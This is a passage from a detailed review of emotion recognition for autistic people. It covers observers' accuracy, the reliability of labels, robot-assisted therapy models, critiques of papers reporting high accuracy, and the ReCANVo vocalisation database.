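Late fusion can leave out the missing signal's model and rescale the remaining weights. If the boy in the example falls silent, the estimated probability of distress becomes (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) / 0.5 = 0.72, up from 0.51, although his face and heart rate are the same as before. For learned fusion, researchers can hide one signal at random during training so that the network can handle gaps. Real gaps are seldom random, though. A child may go quiet or hide from the camera because he is upset, and then the data are missing when a carer would most want an estimate.

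## Can human judges tell what an autistic person feels?

Most emotion recognition models, including the one in the joystick study, are trained on observers' judgements, so they can reproduce any mistakes that observers make about autistic people.

Nobody can observe a feeling directly, so researchers who test human judges need another way to decide which answers are correct. Some ask people to pose an emotion and treat the requested emotion as the correct answer. Others film people reacting to an event and ask the judges which event it was.

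### Posed expressions

*Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?* (Brewer, Biotti and colleagues, 2015) used images of 15 autistic and 12 non-autistic adults posing happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, anger and disgust. Each person posed every emotion three times: once without guidance, once so that the experimenter could guess the emotion, and once while watching their own face on a camera display. The researchers took one frame from each video and cropped out the hair, which gave 486 greyscale images.

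Fourteen autistic and 13 non-autistic adults then judged the images. They saw each face for 0.8 seconds and chose among the six emotions, so guessing would be right 16.7 per cent of the time. They did not know which faces belonged to autistic people. On average they recognised 54 per cent of the non-autistic expressions and 51 per cent of the autistic ones. Each judge saw 216 images from each group, so the gap is six or seven images.

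The size of the gap did not differ significantly between emotions, although it looked widest for happiness. When posers had no further guidance, non-autistic judges recognised 88 per cent of the happy non-autistic faces and 67 per cent of the happy autistic ones. For sadness, they recognised 44 per cent of the non-autistic faces and 52 per cent of the autistic ones.

Autistic judges were no better than non-autistic judges at recognising emotions in autistic people's faces. The researchers concluded that autistic people's expressions vary from person to person rather than following a shared autistic pattern. A few autistic judges saw images of themselves, and they recognised 63 per cent of their own expressions but only 50 per cent of other autistic people's. The few non-autistic judges who saw themselves showed a similar tendency. Because so few people had posed for the images, the researchers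 could not rule out that some subgroups of autistic people share a way of expressing emotion.

Expressions were easier to recognise when posers were trying to communicate and when they could see their own faces, by about the same amount in each group. If autistic posers had not seen the point of showing an emotion, or had not sensed what their faces were doing, these conditions should have helped them more than the other group.

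The judges also rated their confidence from 1 to 9, and their ratings did not differ significantly between autistic and non-autistic faces. Researchers building a dataset may discard labels that raters feel unsure about, but doing so here would probably not have removed the extra mistakes on autistic faces.

### Natural reactions

People who pose an emotion are trying to make themselves understood, but people in daily life often aren't. In *How easy is it to read the minds of people with Autism*, Sheppard, Pillai and colleagues (2016) therefore filmed natural reactions. They recruited 40 boys and young men aged 13 to 21, half of them autistic, on the pretext that they would pose facial expressions. A camera was already running when each one arrived. The researcher told him a joke, texted while he waited, described several mishaps from earlier that day, or gave him three compliments. Five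 autistic and five non-autistic participants experienced each scenario. Afterwards the researchers explained the real purpose and asked permission to use the recordings.

Thirty adults watched the clips without sound. The clips lasted about seven seconds on average, and the viewers had to say which of the four scenarios each person was reacting to. A viewer who always answers "joke" gets every joke right, so the researchers used a score that corrects for favourite answers:

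Unbiased hit rate = (correct answers)² / (clips showing that scenario × times the viewer chose it)

Suppose a viewer recognises four of five joke clips. If they answered "joke" only those four times, the score is 16 / (5 × 4) = 0.8. If they answered "joke" eight times, it falls to 16 / (5 × 8) = 0.4.

Viewers scored higher with non-autistic participants in the waiting, mishap and compliment scenarios, by 0.87 to 1.56 standard deviations. Their scores did not differ significantly for the joke. Another 20 people rated autistic participants as less expressive than non-autistic participants only in the compliment scenario. When a further 20 people described the clips in their own words, they mentioned thoughts and feelings somewhat more often for the autistic participants. The researchers suggest that people speculate more when behaviour is hard to interpret.

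This experiment scored viewers on whether they identified the right event, but the same event can cause different feelings. If an autistic teenager finds compliments from a stranger embarrassing, a viewer might recognise the embarrassment and still choose the wrong scenario. Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and contrast their results with those of Faso and colleagues, who played participants recordings of their own accounts of emotional events. In that study, which included only six autistic and six non-autistic participants, observers identified the autistic participants' expressions more accurately but rated them as less natural.

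Alkhaldi, Sheppard and Mitchell (2019) reanalysed the scenario data in *Is There a Link Between Autistic People Being Perceived Unfavorably* by calculating how often viewers read each filmed person correctly. The autistic participants were still harder to read overall, but the gap no longer differed significantly between scenarios. Each scenario had five people per group, so one or two unusual individuals can have a large effect.

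The researchers also asked 31 new viewers to rate the filmed people on qualities such as likeability, trustworthiness and intelligence. When the researchers excluded the waiting scenario, people who were harder to read received lower ratings, with a correlation of 0.58. The link remained after they accounted for diagnosis. It doesn't show which causes which, but it suggests a risk for emotion labels, since a rater who finds someone awkward might rate that person's mood as more negative.

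### How autistic people's expressions differ

*Alexithymia and Atypical Facial Expressions in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Trevisan, 2018) combined 39 studies with 684 autistic and 674 comparison participants. The table gives the difference between the groups as Hedges' g, which is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, corrected for small samples. A negative value means the autistic group scored lower.

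| What the studies measured | Number of results | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the social situation, including sharing emotion with others | 8 | −1.27 |
| Quality, such as how natural or awkward expressions look | 11 | −1.03 |
| Accuracy when automatically mimicking a face | 7 | −0.55 |
| Frequency or duration | 18 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy when posing or deliberately imitating | 9 | −0.33 |
| Intensity | 9 | −0.06 (not significant) |
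| Reaction time | 5 | 0.09 (not significant) |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −1.03 means that the average autistic participant scores below about 85 per cent of the comparison group. A g of −0.38 means that they score below about 65 per cent, so the groups overlap considerably in how often they show emotion. Observers find autistic people's expressions odd much more consistently than they find them weak.

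The overall difference was smaller in older participants and in those without intellectual disability. It was also smaller in studies that matched the groups on both age and intellectual ability (−0.18) than in studies that matched them on only one (about −0.49). Spontaneous expressions differed more (−0.38) than those produced on request (−0.16), so experiments with posed faces may understate how hard autistic people are to read in daily life. Trevisan advises caution about these comparisons, which mix very different tasks. Trevisan also could not examine sex differences because so few autistic women and girls had taken part.

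Part of the difference probably comes from how clinicians diagnose autism. *Positive, negative, neutral—or unknown?* points out that the formal criteria have always included unusual emotional expression. A person whose facial expressions look ordinary is therefore somewhat less likely to be diagnosed and to appear in a study's autistic group.

### Emotion in the voice

Findings on the voice are less consistent. Okuizumi, Terada and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic features of emotional expression in 5-year-old children with autism spectrum disorder*, recorded 19 autistic and 19 non-autistic children in Japan. The children first named actions in pictures, such as throwing a ball, then said what they liked ("I like giraffes") and disliked. For each sentence, the researchers subtracted the lowest pitch from the highest.

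The non-autistic children used a wider pitch range when they talked about things they liked than in the other two settings. The autistic children's pitch range did not differ significantly between settings, and even when naming actions, they used a wider range than the non-autistic children. A model that uses a wide pitch range as a sign of enthusiasm could therefore wrongly label an autistic child as enthusiastic when the child is just describing a picture.

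The study was small, and octave errors could have distorted the pitch ranges. The researchers also analysed the change between settings separately in each group, but a significant change in only one group does not establish that the groups changed by different amounts. Nobody listened to the recordings to judge the emotion.

In *How neurotypical listeners recognize emotions expressed through vocal cues by speakers* (Gibson, Schmidt-Kassow and Paulmann, 2023), 53 listeners tried to identify emotions in the voices of six autistic and six non-autistic adults. The speakers read sentences with emotionally neutral content in an angry, fearful, happy, neutral, sad or pleasantly surprised voice. Listeners recognised every emotion better from non-autistic men than from autistic men. Among women, the detailed comparisons show a difference only for fear, which listeners recognised better from non-autistic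 speakers. The researchers nevertheless write in their summary that listeners did better with the autistic women on the other emotions. The women's results come from three autistic speakers aged 38 to 44 and two non-autistic speakers aged 23 and 26, so age could also explain any difference.

Gibson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which listeners recognised autistic speakers' emotions more accurately but found their voices awkward or less natural. Exaggerated intonation could explain both results, because it makes the intended emotion obvious but sounds unusual.

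### The double empathy problem

Psychologists have often attributed failed communication to a deficit in the autistic person, especially in "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Milton (2012), in *On the ontological status of autism*, rejected this explanation and described a "double empathy problem", in which two people who experience the world very differently each have trouble understanding the other. Milton argued that non-autistic people's ideas of what autistic people feel are often "wildly inaccurate", but that non-autistic people seldom need to correct them. Autistic people face such misunderstandings every day and have to learn how the majority thinks to get by. The paper was theoretical and included no experiment.

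The experiments with faces and natural reactions support the claim that non-autistic people misread autistic people. But they also fit a deficit theory, since autistic people's signals could be unclear to everyone. A better test is how well autistic people understand each other. If the problem is a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people, two autistic people should understand each other better than a mixed pair does.

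Studies of conversation tend to support this prediction. In a task described in *The social self*, autistic pairs passed information to one another about as well as non-autistic pairs, while mixed pairs did worse and reported less rapport. According to *Communication in Autistic Adults*, mutual gaze and small signs of listening, such as "mm-hm", go with more rapport in non-autistic pairs, but autistic pairs feel more rapport when they use fewer of these signals. Software that counted eye contact as a sign of a good conversation would therefore misjudge some autistic pairs. *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions* cites interviews in which autistic adults said they found other autistic people easier to read.

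Studies of isolated signals give less support. In the experiment by Brewer and colleagues, autistic judges had no advantage in reading autistic faces. Alkhaldi and colleagues describe a similar result by Edey and colleagues, who asked people to act out behaviour such as mocking or coaxing by moving geometric shapes. Both autistic and non-autistic viewers understood the animations better when a non-autistic person had made them.

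Livingston and colleagues (2024) criticised the double empathy theory for lacking a clear definition of empathy and called its evidence base "precarious". Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that the deficit theory has the same weakness, since a review found 31 conceptions of empathy in autism research. They also argue that autistic people grow up among non-autistic norms, which affect how they behave with each other, so trouble between two autistic people would not contradict the double empathy theory. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because both success and failure in autistic pairs would fit it.

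The findings on conversations and on isolated signals could both be right. People in a conversation can ask questions and adjust to each other, but a judge who sees a still face for less than a second cannot. Hiring autistic raters therefore won't necessarily make labels of short clips more accurate, though it may be worthwhile for other reasons.

### Asking the person

An alternative is to use autistic people's own reports of how they felt. In *Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person*, Rum, Genzer and colleagues (2025) showed 99 non-autistic students a video of an autistic adult telling a story from their life. The students reported how they thought the storyteller felt, and the researchers compared their answers with what the storyteller reported feeling.

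This method depends on how well the person can identify their own feelings. Alexithymia is difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions, and Brewer and colleagues cite research in which about half of autistic people had it to a severe degree. Someone with alexithymia may notice a pounding heart and a tight stomach but be unable to say whether they are anxious, angry or excited. If they have to choose an emotion on a questionnaire, they may guess or pick the one that seems to fit the situation. Many autistic people do not have alexithymia, though, and some non-autistic people do, so an autism diagnosis is no reason to dismiss what someone says about their feelings.

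Alexithymia may also reduce facial expression. Trevisan, Bowering and Birmingham (2016), in *Alexithymia, but not autism spectrum disorder, may be related to the production*, showed emotional videos to autistic and non-autistic children and measured their expressions with software. Children with more alexithymic traits showed less facial expression, while autistic traits, IQ and sex were not linked to expression. If this finding holds more widely, observers' labels and self-reports can fail for the same people. A distressed girl might neither report nor show her distress, so her answer and an observer's label would agree but both be wrong.

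Researchers can reduce the problem by asking simpler questions, such as whether an experience is pleasant or unpleasant, and by accepting "I don't know" as an answer. They can also measure alexithymia and check whether a model does worse for people with high scores. The usual alexithymia questionnaire for adults has a weakness, since it asks people to judge how well they know their feelings.

### Do expressions reveal emotion in anyone?

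Comparisons between autistic and non-autistic people often treat non-autistic expressions as a reliable standard. This assumption draws on basic emotion theory, which holds that a few emotions, usually anger, fear, disgust, sadness, surprise and happiness, are innate and have characteristic expressions.

Barrett and colleagues (2019) argued in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* that the evidence does not support reading emotions from faces in this way. They asked how often people make the expected face when they feel an emotion and when they don't, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they may also cry, smile or keep a straight face, and they may scowl because they are concentrating.

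In an invented example, a person is angry 5 per cent of the time and scowls in 30 per cent of angry moments and 10 per cent of other moments. Angry scowls then take up 1.5 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.30) and other scowls 9.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.10). The person is three times as likely to scowl when angry, but is angry during only 14 per cent of scowls (1.5 / 11).

Defenders of basic emotions reply that the theory never required everyone to make the same face every time. People hide or exaggerate their feelings to suit the occasion, and they often feel several emotions at once. Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) argued in *Mapping the Passions* that the debate had concentrated too much on six emotions and their stereotyped faces, and that people can distinguish many more emotions from the face, voice and body.

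The results of Brewer and colleagues partly support both sides. Judges recognised non-autistic expressions far more often than chance would predict, which suggests that people share some idea of what each emotion looks like. But they got 46 per cent wrong, even though the posers were trying to show a particular emotion. For non-autistic fear posed without guidance, non-autistic judges were right only 28 per cent of the time. Because the emotions were posed, even perfect recognition would not show that people make these faces when they feel the emotions.

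Autism makes the problem harder because the link between expression and feeling may differ more from one person to another. Suppose an autistic boy is angry as often as the person in the example but also scowls when concentrating, so he scowls in 20 per cent of the moments when he isn't angry. Then only about 7 per cent of his scowls indicate anger. A model trained on average rates from other people would overestimate his anger, and adding his voice and posture would help only if the model interpreted them correctly. Recordings of the boy in known situations could help it learn his habits.

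Okuizumi and colleagues suggest comparing emotional speech on scales of valence and arousal, partly because some theorists hold that people construct emotion categories from context. But an observer who mistakes concentration for displeasure will still rate the valence wrongly.

### What the labels measure

Neither Brewer and colleagues nor Sheppard and colleagues tested clinicians or parents as separate groups of judges. Labels from clinicians and parents have different strengths from those of strangers, but professional training or knowing someone well does not guarantee accuracy.

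| Source of the label | What the source can draw on | What the label records | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | Usually only the recording | The impression the person makes on people who do not know them | They may misread unusual expressions without feeling less confident |
| Clinicians | Experience with many autistic people | A professional interpretation of behaviour | Training in scoring autistic behaviour is not training in recognising one person's feelings |
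| Parents | Long experience of one person and their circumstances | An interpretation based on that person's habits | They may infer the feeling from the situation, or see what they expect |
| The person | Direct experience | What the person can notice and is willing to report | Alexithymia, limited language, masking or poor memory may affect the answer |

If autistic people's expressions are idiosyncratic, parents should be better than strangers at judging their own child's emotions, because they know the child's habits. Caregivers' labels are also often the only practical choice for people who speak little. But Trevisan describes a study in which mothers of autistic children reported more negative and less positive emotion in their children than other mothers did. When the children watched emotional videos in the same study, the autistic children showed more of both than the other children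 did. The mothers may still have been right about their children's emotions at home.

Parents' labels can also depend on information that a model lacks. A mother who knows that her son's bus was late may recognise that he is upset. If his voice sounds the same as usual, a model that receives only the audio cannot learn to reproduce her label, even if it is correct.

A model's high score against observers' labels doesn't show how accurately it identifies feelings. Suppose a person is either calm or distressed, observers' labels are right 70 per cent of the time, and a model agrees with the labels 80 per cent of the time. The model is right when it agrees with a correct label or disagrees with a wrong one. If its disagreements are unrelated to the observers' mistakes, it is right about the feeling 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 per cent of the time. The true figure could be anywhere from 50 to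 90 per cent, depending on how often the model disagrees with wrong labels rather than correct ones, but the researchers would report 80 per cent in every case.

A model trained on strangers' labels therefore learns to predict how similar strangers would interpret a recording. This can be useful, for instance to show a teacher that a pupil's tone is likely to sound angry to others. Concluding that the pupil is angry requires further evidence, such as the pupil's own reports, the judgement of people who know them well and a record of what was happening at the time.

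## Recognising emotion during robot-assisted sessions

Researchers often record autistic children while they play or learn with a robot. Many of the children enjoy robots, and a robot that recognised when a child was upset or losing interest could change the activity. For now, a person usually controls the robot from out of sight. To replace that person, software would have to reproduce an observer's moment-to-moment impression of the child, whether or not that impression is correct.

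### Emotion from the voice

The joystick study comes from DE-ENIGMA, an EU-funded project that recorded autistic children in British and Serbian schools as they practised recognising emotions. *Evaluating the Impact of Voice Activity Detection on Speech Emotion Recognition*, by Milling, Baird and colleagues, uses the British recordings, which cover 84 sessions with 19 boys and six girls. The children were eight years old on average, and each had up to five sessions of about 12 minutes. A researcher led every session and, for 12 of the 25 children, also operated Zeno, a humanoid robot that can make facial expressions.

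The recordings last 17 hours 20 minutes and contain 10 hours 42 minutes of speech and other vocal sounds, of which only 2 hours 18 minutes come from the children. Several children spoke little or not at all, and the researchers did much of the talking.

The five raters who produced the valence and arousal curves could see the child's face and what was happening in the room, but the model received only sound. If a silent child smiled, the raters could raise their valence ratings without any change in the audio. Even a perfect model of the voice would therefore miss part of what the raters recorded.

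Milling and colleagues used data from 12 children to train their models, four to compare versions during development and nine for the final test. Each group had worked with a different researcher. The researchers' voices fill much of the audio, so if the groups had shared a researcher, a model might have learned that this person speaks softly when a child is distressed, and done well in the test for that reason.

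The team trained one detector to find the children's voices and another to find any voice. Both use 130 low-level descriptors and a recurrent neural network that processes each second of sound forwards and backwards. The detector for any voice reached an AUC of 0.850, but the one for children's voices reached only 0.662.

The researchers set each detector's threshold so that its miss rate equalled its false-alarm rate. Both rates were 21.5 per cent for detecting any voice and 38.1 per cent for detecting children's voices. Detecting children's voices is harder because it requires distinguishing children from adults as well as speech from silence. The child detector was also trained on less than a quarter as much vocal sound, and the children's voices and language levels varied widely.

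In all, the child detector kept 17,944 seconds of audio, but human annotators had marked only 10,961 seconds as containing enough of a child's voice. Even if the detector found all of those seconds, 39 per cent of the audio it kept did not contain enough of a child's voice.

The emotion model uses the eGeMAPS features of each second of audio that a detector keeps. The researchers trained separate networks for valence and arousal, and tested six methods of choosing the audio, including WebRTC, a free voice detector from Google. The table gives the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) for each method, where 1 is perfect agreement with the raters and 0 is none.

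| Audio given to the emotion model | Seconds kept | Valence, development | Valence, test | Arousal, development | Arousal, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child detector | 17,944 | 0.200 | 0.021 | 0.201 | 0.168 |
| Detector for any voice | 40,013 | 0.012 | 0.117 | 0.100 | 0.154 |
| WebRTC | 29,918 | 0.140 | 0.063 | 0.263 | 0.098 |
| Child's voice, marked by people | 10,961 | 0.153 | 0.085 | 0.182 | 0.145 |
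| Any voice, marked by people | 47,184 | −0.032 | 0.120 | 0.166 | 0.105 |
| All audio | 62,370 | 0.133 | 0.024 | 0.093 | 0.049 |

The highest CCC was 0.263, for arousal in the four children in the development set, but the same detector scored only 0.098 on the nine children in the test set. The highest of 24 uncertain results probably overstates performance, so the test results are a better guide. The best CCCs in the test set were 0.168 for arousal and 0.120 for valence.

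If the predictions have the same average and spread as the ratings, and both follow bell curves, a CCC of 0.168 has only a small practical effect. When the model places a second of the session in the upper half for arousal, the raters' curve is also in its upper half about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because CCC also falls when the predictions have the wrong average or spread. Still, a robot that slowed down whenever this model detected high arousal would do so at nearly random moments.

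A small average error would not make the model more useful. For valence among children in the development set, the detector for any voice gave one of the two smallest errors (a root mean squared error of 0.160), yet its CCC was only 0.012. A model can keep its errors small by always predicting close to the average, but then its predictions won't show a teacher when a child's mood changes.

Even the low CCC values may overstate how well the model follows an individual child, because the researchers joined all the sessions in each group into one long sequence before calculating CCC. A model that gave a generally lively child higher arousal values throughout could raise its CCC somewhat, even if it missed every change in that child's arousal.

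Better voice detection alone probably won't solve the problem. Even with human annotations standing in for a perfect detector, the test results for the child's voice were only 0.145 for arousal and 0.085 for valence. Xu and colleagues found that newer systems separate speakers much better, but the emotion model would still be trained on few children, with long silences and ratings that depend partly on the video.

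### Adapting a model to each child

Because autistic children differ so much in how they show emotion, some researchers adjust their models to each child. Rudovic, Lee and colleagues did this in *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement* (2018), with 17 children in Japan and 18 in Serbia, aged 3 to 13. Each child spent about 25 minutes with a therapist and NAO, a humanoid robot, learning to recognise and imitate emotions.

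Cameras and a microphone recorded the child's face, body and voice. A wristband measured heart rate, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement. At least one type of signal was missing in 48 per cent of the data, for example because the child's face was out of view or the child refused to wear the wristband. Five experts rated valence, arousal and engagement on scales from −1 to +1, and the researchers averaged their ratings to make the labels.

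The model is a neural network whose layers become more and more specific to the child:

1. The first layer compresses the sensor measurements into 250 numbers and reduces the effect of noise and gaps.
2. The next layer combines these numbers with a therapist's 15 scores for the child on the Childhood Autism Rating Scale (CARS), which covers behaviour such as imitation and nervousness.
3. A further layer depends on the child's country.
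4. Another depends on the child's sex within that country.
5. The last layers belong to the individual child and estimate valence, arousal and engagement.

The researchers first trained a general network on data from all the children. They then copied its layers for each country, sex and child, and adjusted each copy with data from the children it applied to. A Serbian girl's data, for example, would adjust the layers for Serbian children, for Serbian girls and for herself. Her own layers start from patterns common to all the children, so they need less data than a model trained from scratch.

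The country layer may reflect differences between the children other than culture. The Serbian children had more marked autistic traits, with an average CARS score of 40.3 compared with 31.8 for the Japanese children. They also moved more, which interfered with the wristband's readings. Heart rate, skin conductance and temperature were much more useful in Japan than in Serbia. In both countries, body movement was the most useful single type of signal, and audio was the least useful because of background noise.

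The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). For two series of ratings, the version they used for the coders is equivalent to:

ICC = 2 r s₁ s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)

The ICC formula used here is the CCC formula without the term for the difference between the averages. If every prediction is two points too high but otherwise perfect, the ICC is still 1. An ICC of 0.59 is therefore easier to reach than a CCC of 0.59, and neither means that 59 per cent of the predictions are correct.

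| | Valence | Arousal | Engagement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between human coders | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| General model | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Personalised model | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The personalised model did significantly better than the general one for 24 of the 35 children on valence, 23 on arousal and 31 on engagement. It was better on all three for only 15 children. Some children's results got worse, including those of the two Japanese girls, whose shared layer was trained only on their own data.

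The personalised model's average ICC of 0.59 is higher than the agreement between coders, but this doesn't show that the model is better than a human coder. The researchers compared each coder with other individual coders but compared the model with the average of all five, which is easier to match because individual mistakes partly cancel out. If the coders' errors were independent and equally large, a single coder would have an ICC of about 0.66 with the average of the other four, higher than the model's score. Rudovic and colleagues also caution that their result does not mean that people are worse at the task than the model.

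The improvement over the general model is uncertain too, because of how the researchers divided the data. They had one session per child and randomly assigned 40 per cent of its samples to training, 20 per cent to choosing the best version of the model and 40 per cent to testing. About 64 per cent of test samples therefore have a training sample immediately before or after them (1 − 0.6²). The roughly 500,000 samples average nearly ten a second, and a child's posture and the coders' ratings hardly change in a tenth of a second, so a model can do well by matching test samples to nearly identical training samples.

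A layer trained on one child's data can use such matches especially well. In *Toward Personalized Affect-Aware Socially Assistive Robot Tutors in Long-Term Interventions for Children*, Shi, Groechel, Rudovic and colleagues (2021) concluded that this overlap in time probably explained the improvement.

Shi and colleagues therefore tested their personalised models on later sessions. Their data covered 19 sessions with four autistic children who used a robot at home, and the models classified arousal and valence as high or low. Giving extra weight to a child's own earlier data raised the AUC by two percentage points for arousal and three for valence, compared with a generic model. These gains are small but more credible than gains measured on a random split.

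Neither study tested personalisation on a child who was new to the model. The network built by Rudovic and colleagues has no individual layers for such a child. The researchers suggest adding these layers and keeping the rest of the network, but someone would first have to rate part of the child's behaviour by hand. Their training data included ratings for about ten minutes of each session. Even the general model's score of 0.54 comes from children whose data it had already used.

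MIT Media Lab's *Personalized Machine Learning for Autism Therapy*, a public Q&A, gives the result as about 60 per cent agreement with human experts. It also tells parents that the technology needs more work with clinicians and therapists before it is ready for everyday use.

### Engagement with a robot at home

Engagement is easier to observe than emotion, and researchers have tested models of it on children the models were not trained on. Jain, Thiagarajan and colleagues studied seven autistic children aged three to seven (*Modeling Engagement in Long-Term, In-Home Socially Assistive Robot Interventions for Children*, 2020). For a month, the children played number games on a tablet at home while a small robot called Kiwi gave feedback. The researchers counted a child as engaged who paid full attention, responded promptly to the robot or asked someone in the room for guidance, so a frustrated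 child could still count as engaged.

Models tested on children who were not in their training data reached an AUC of about 0.90, as did models trained on random samples from all the children. But recall, the share of disengaged moments the models found, was 61 per cent for new children, compared with 82 per cent under random sampling.

Training on the child's own early sessions gave the lowest recall, 45 per cent, probably because the children were more attentive at the start. One child was engaged 82 per cent of the time in the first tenth of the month and 19 per cent in the last, so the early recordings contained few examples of the disengagement that later became common.

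A model with these weaknesses may still be of some use, because a robot doesn't need to detect every brief glance away. Lapses longer than 9.5 seconds made up three-quarters of the time that children were disengaged. Jain and colleagues used recordings of the sessions to test a rule for prompting a child whenever the estimated probability of engagement averaged less than 0.35 over three seconds. The robot would have responded to 73 per cent of the long lapses, but also interrupted 15 per cent of the periods when a child was engaged. Because the rule was applied only after the sessions, the results don't show whether the prompts would have worked.

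Most of the information came from the camera and the game, not the child's voice. A model using only seven measurements had an AUC within five percentage points of the full model's. These measurements included how long the session lasted, how many people were present, where the child was looking and how many answers were wrong. Models that used only sound had an AUC about 20 percentage points lower than those that used only visual features.

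Shrestha and colleagues later reused the recordings of these seven children to test whether separating the speakers would make the sound more useful. They tested each model on one child's session after training it on that child's earlier sessions and on data from the other children. The best AUCs were only about 0.6, and separating the speakers did not improve them significantly.

Results for individual children were also poor. Even with the speakers separated, the AUC for detecting engagement from the child's voice alone ranged from 0.556 to 0.634. The child with the most one-sided data was engaged in 86 per cent of the clips. The model was right 74 per cent of the time for this child, less often than a rule that always answered "engaged", and its F1 score for detecting disengagement was 0.184.

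Better engagement models would not necessarily make robot sessions more helpful, because a child can be fully engaged with a robot without applying what they learn to interactions with other people. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026), a study of a social robot in autistic children's homes, argues that researchers should check for this transfer, for instance by looking at whether children approach a parent or another child more often.

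### Papers that report more than 85 per cent accuracy

Several papers from 2025 report much better results. One of them, *Applying a Convolutional Vision Transformer for Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism*, combines face and speech. The researchers filmed 33 autistic children aged four and five during one-to-one lessons at a rehabilitation centre in Zhejiang, China. They cut the recordings into 0.2-second pieces, each with a picture of the child's face and a spectrogram, an image of the sound's energy at each frequency.

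The model labels each piece as calm, happy, sad or angry. Its accuracy was 79.12 per cent using the face, 83.47 per cent using the sound and 90.73 per cent using both. Calm was the most common label, at 31.7 per cent, so always answering "calm" would be far less accurate.

The researchers state that each child's data appeared in only one of the training, validation and test sets, which makes the test speaker-independent. However, the test set held only a tenth of the data, or three or four children if each contributed a similar amount. The paper gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 89.86 to 91.60 per cent, but this was calculated as if thousands of pieces were independent. Accuracy for individual children ranged from 82.4 to 97.1 per cent, so testing another three or four children could easily give a result outside that interval.

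The labels also rely more on the face than on sound. A rehabilitation trainer based the labelling rules on movements of the facial muscles, and the team then labelled the face and the sound from the same moment together. The researchers describe children who keep a calm face when angry but scream repeatedly. A rater following these rules could label such a moment as calm, and the model would then be trained to classify the scream as calm too.

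The task was in some ways easier than DE-ENIGMA's. The team discarded clips in which the child made few sounds and screened the images by hand, whereas Milling and colleagues tried to follow whole sessions. Choosing among four emotions also requires less precision than predicting a curve. Even so, 83.47 per cent is surprisingly high for 0.2 seconds of sound, which is roughly one syllable.

A second speech model, which used MFCCs instead of spectrograms, reached only 25.72 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four classes. MFCCs are calculated from the same kind of spectrogram, so they should retain some of the emotional information. The researchers conclude that spectrograms represent autistic children's emotions better, but they report that the MFCC model had not trained properly. A test on children from another centre would show more clearly whether the spectrogram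 model recognises emotion.

*AI-Driven Emotion Recognition for Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Manjula, Ilayaraja and Sharma, 2025) reports 86.67 per cent accuracy for a model that combines face and speech. The model's two classes are autistic and non-autistic, so despite the paper's title, it is a diagnostic classifier and doesn't recognise emotions.

The speech part of the model doesn't use sound either, only measures from written transcripts, such as the number of words and the average length of an utterance. The transcripts come from two collections covering 70 children, 29 of them autistic. To balance the groups, the researchers added 12 artificial cases, for a total of 82. The speech model was right in 13 of 17 test cases. Since 17 is about a fifth of 82, the researchers may have added the artificial cases before setting aside the test data, so some of the 17 may not be real children.

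The photographs come from a separate collection, so the model combines one child's face with another child's transcript. Accuracy was 86.00 per cent with the photographs alone and 86.67 per cent after adding the transcripts. That is a difference of two photographs in a test set of 300, which could easily be chance, though Manjula and colleagues treat it as evidence that the two sources complement each other.

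*A Hybrid Deep Learning Framework for Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism* reports the highest accuracy, 96.2 per cent, using faces alone. The study included 15 children and took its emotion labels from existing software, which found a usable face in only 39.5 per cent of the video frames. The software labelled 8,969 faces as neutral but only 79 as fearful, so the model could achieve high overall accuracy even if it recognised fear poorly.

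The researchers compared the software's labels with a psychologist's, using photographs of other autistic children. They started with 100 photographs and removed some that were hard to label, leaving 61. Their weighted combination of two programs agreed with the psychologist on 55 of the 61 (90.16 per cent). They report 67.07 per cent for one of the programs alone, which matches 55 correct answers out of 82 but no whole number out of 61. The apparent improvement may therefore come from leaving out 21 difficult photographs.

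The new model's scores raise another doubt. For each face, the model divides a total of 1 among seven emotions, so equal scores would be 0.143 each. The average scores that the paper lists range from 0.139 to 0.146, and each emotion's score hardly varies from one face to the next. Scores this close to equal mean that the model gave no emotion a much higher score than the others, although the researchers interpret the small variation as a sign of low uncertainty.

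## Interpreting sounds and body signals from people with little or no speech

People who speak few or no words still squeal, grunt, hum and yell. Close relatives often learn what these sounds mean, but a new teacher or a hospital nurse may not know. Narain (2021), in a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to train software on the relatives' knowledge so that other people could use that knowledge. Little earlier work existed, though Kowallik and Schweinberger mention one preliminary study of four children without speech, in which software detected repetitive vocal sounds and predicted how frustrated the children seemed.

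### The ReCANVo recordings

*ReCANVo* (Johnson, Narain and colleagues, 2023) describes the public database that the MIT project produced. The database contains 7,077 sounds from six males and two females aged 6 to 23, all with fewer than ten spoken words. Four are diagnosed with autism alone. Three are autistic and also have Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or a rare genetic disorder. The eighth has cerebral palsy and no autism diagnosis, so results for the whole group are not only about autistic people.

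The researchers posted each family a small audio recorder and a phone with a labelling app. Magnets held the recorder to the person's clothes, or a relative kept it nearby if the person disliked the feel of it. Families recorded during everyday life over 4 to 64 weeks. Recording in everyday life matters because some people communicate quite differently, or not at all, with strangers in a laboratory.

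The app offered every family the same six labels:

| Label | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Frustrated | Frustration or anger, usually about something specific |
| Dysregulated | General distress, discomfort, boredom or overstimulation |
| Delighted | Excitement or great happiness |
| Self-talk | Contented or playful sounds with no obvious message |
| Request | Asking for something |
| Social | Social sounds that no more specific label fits |

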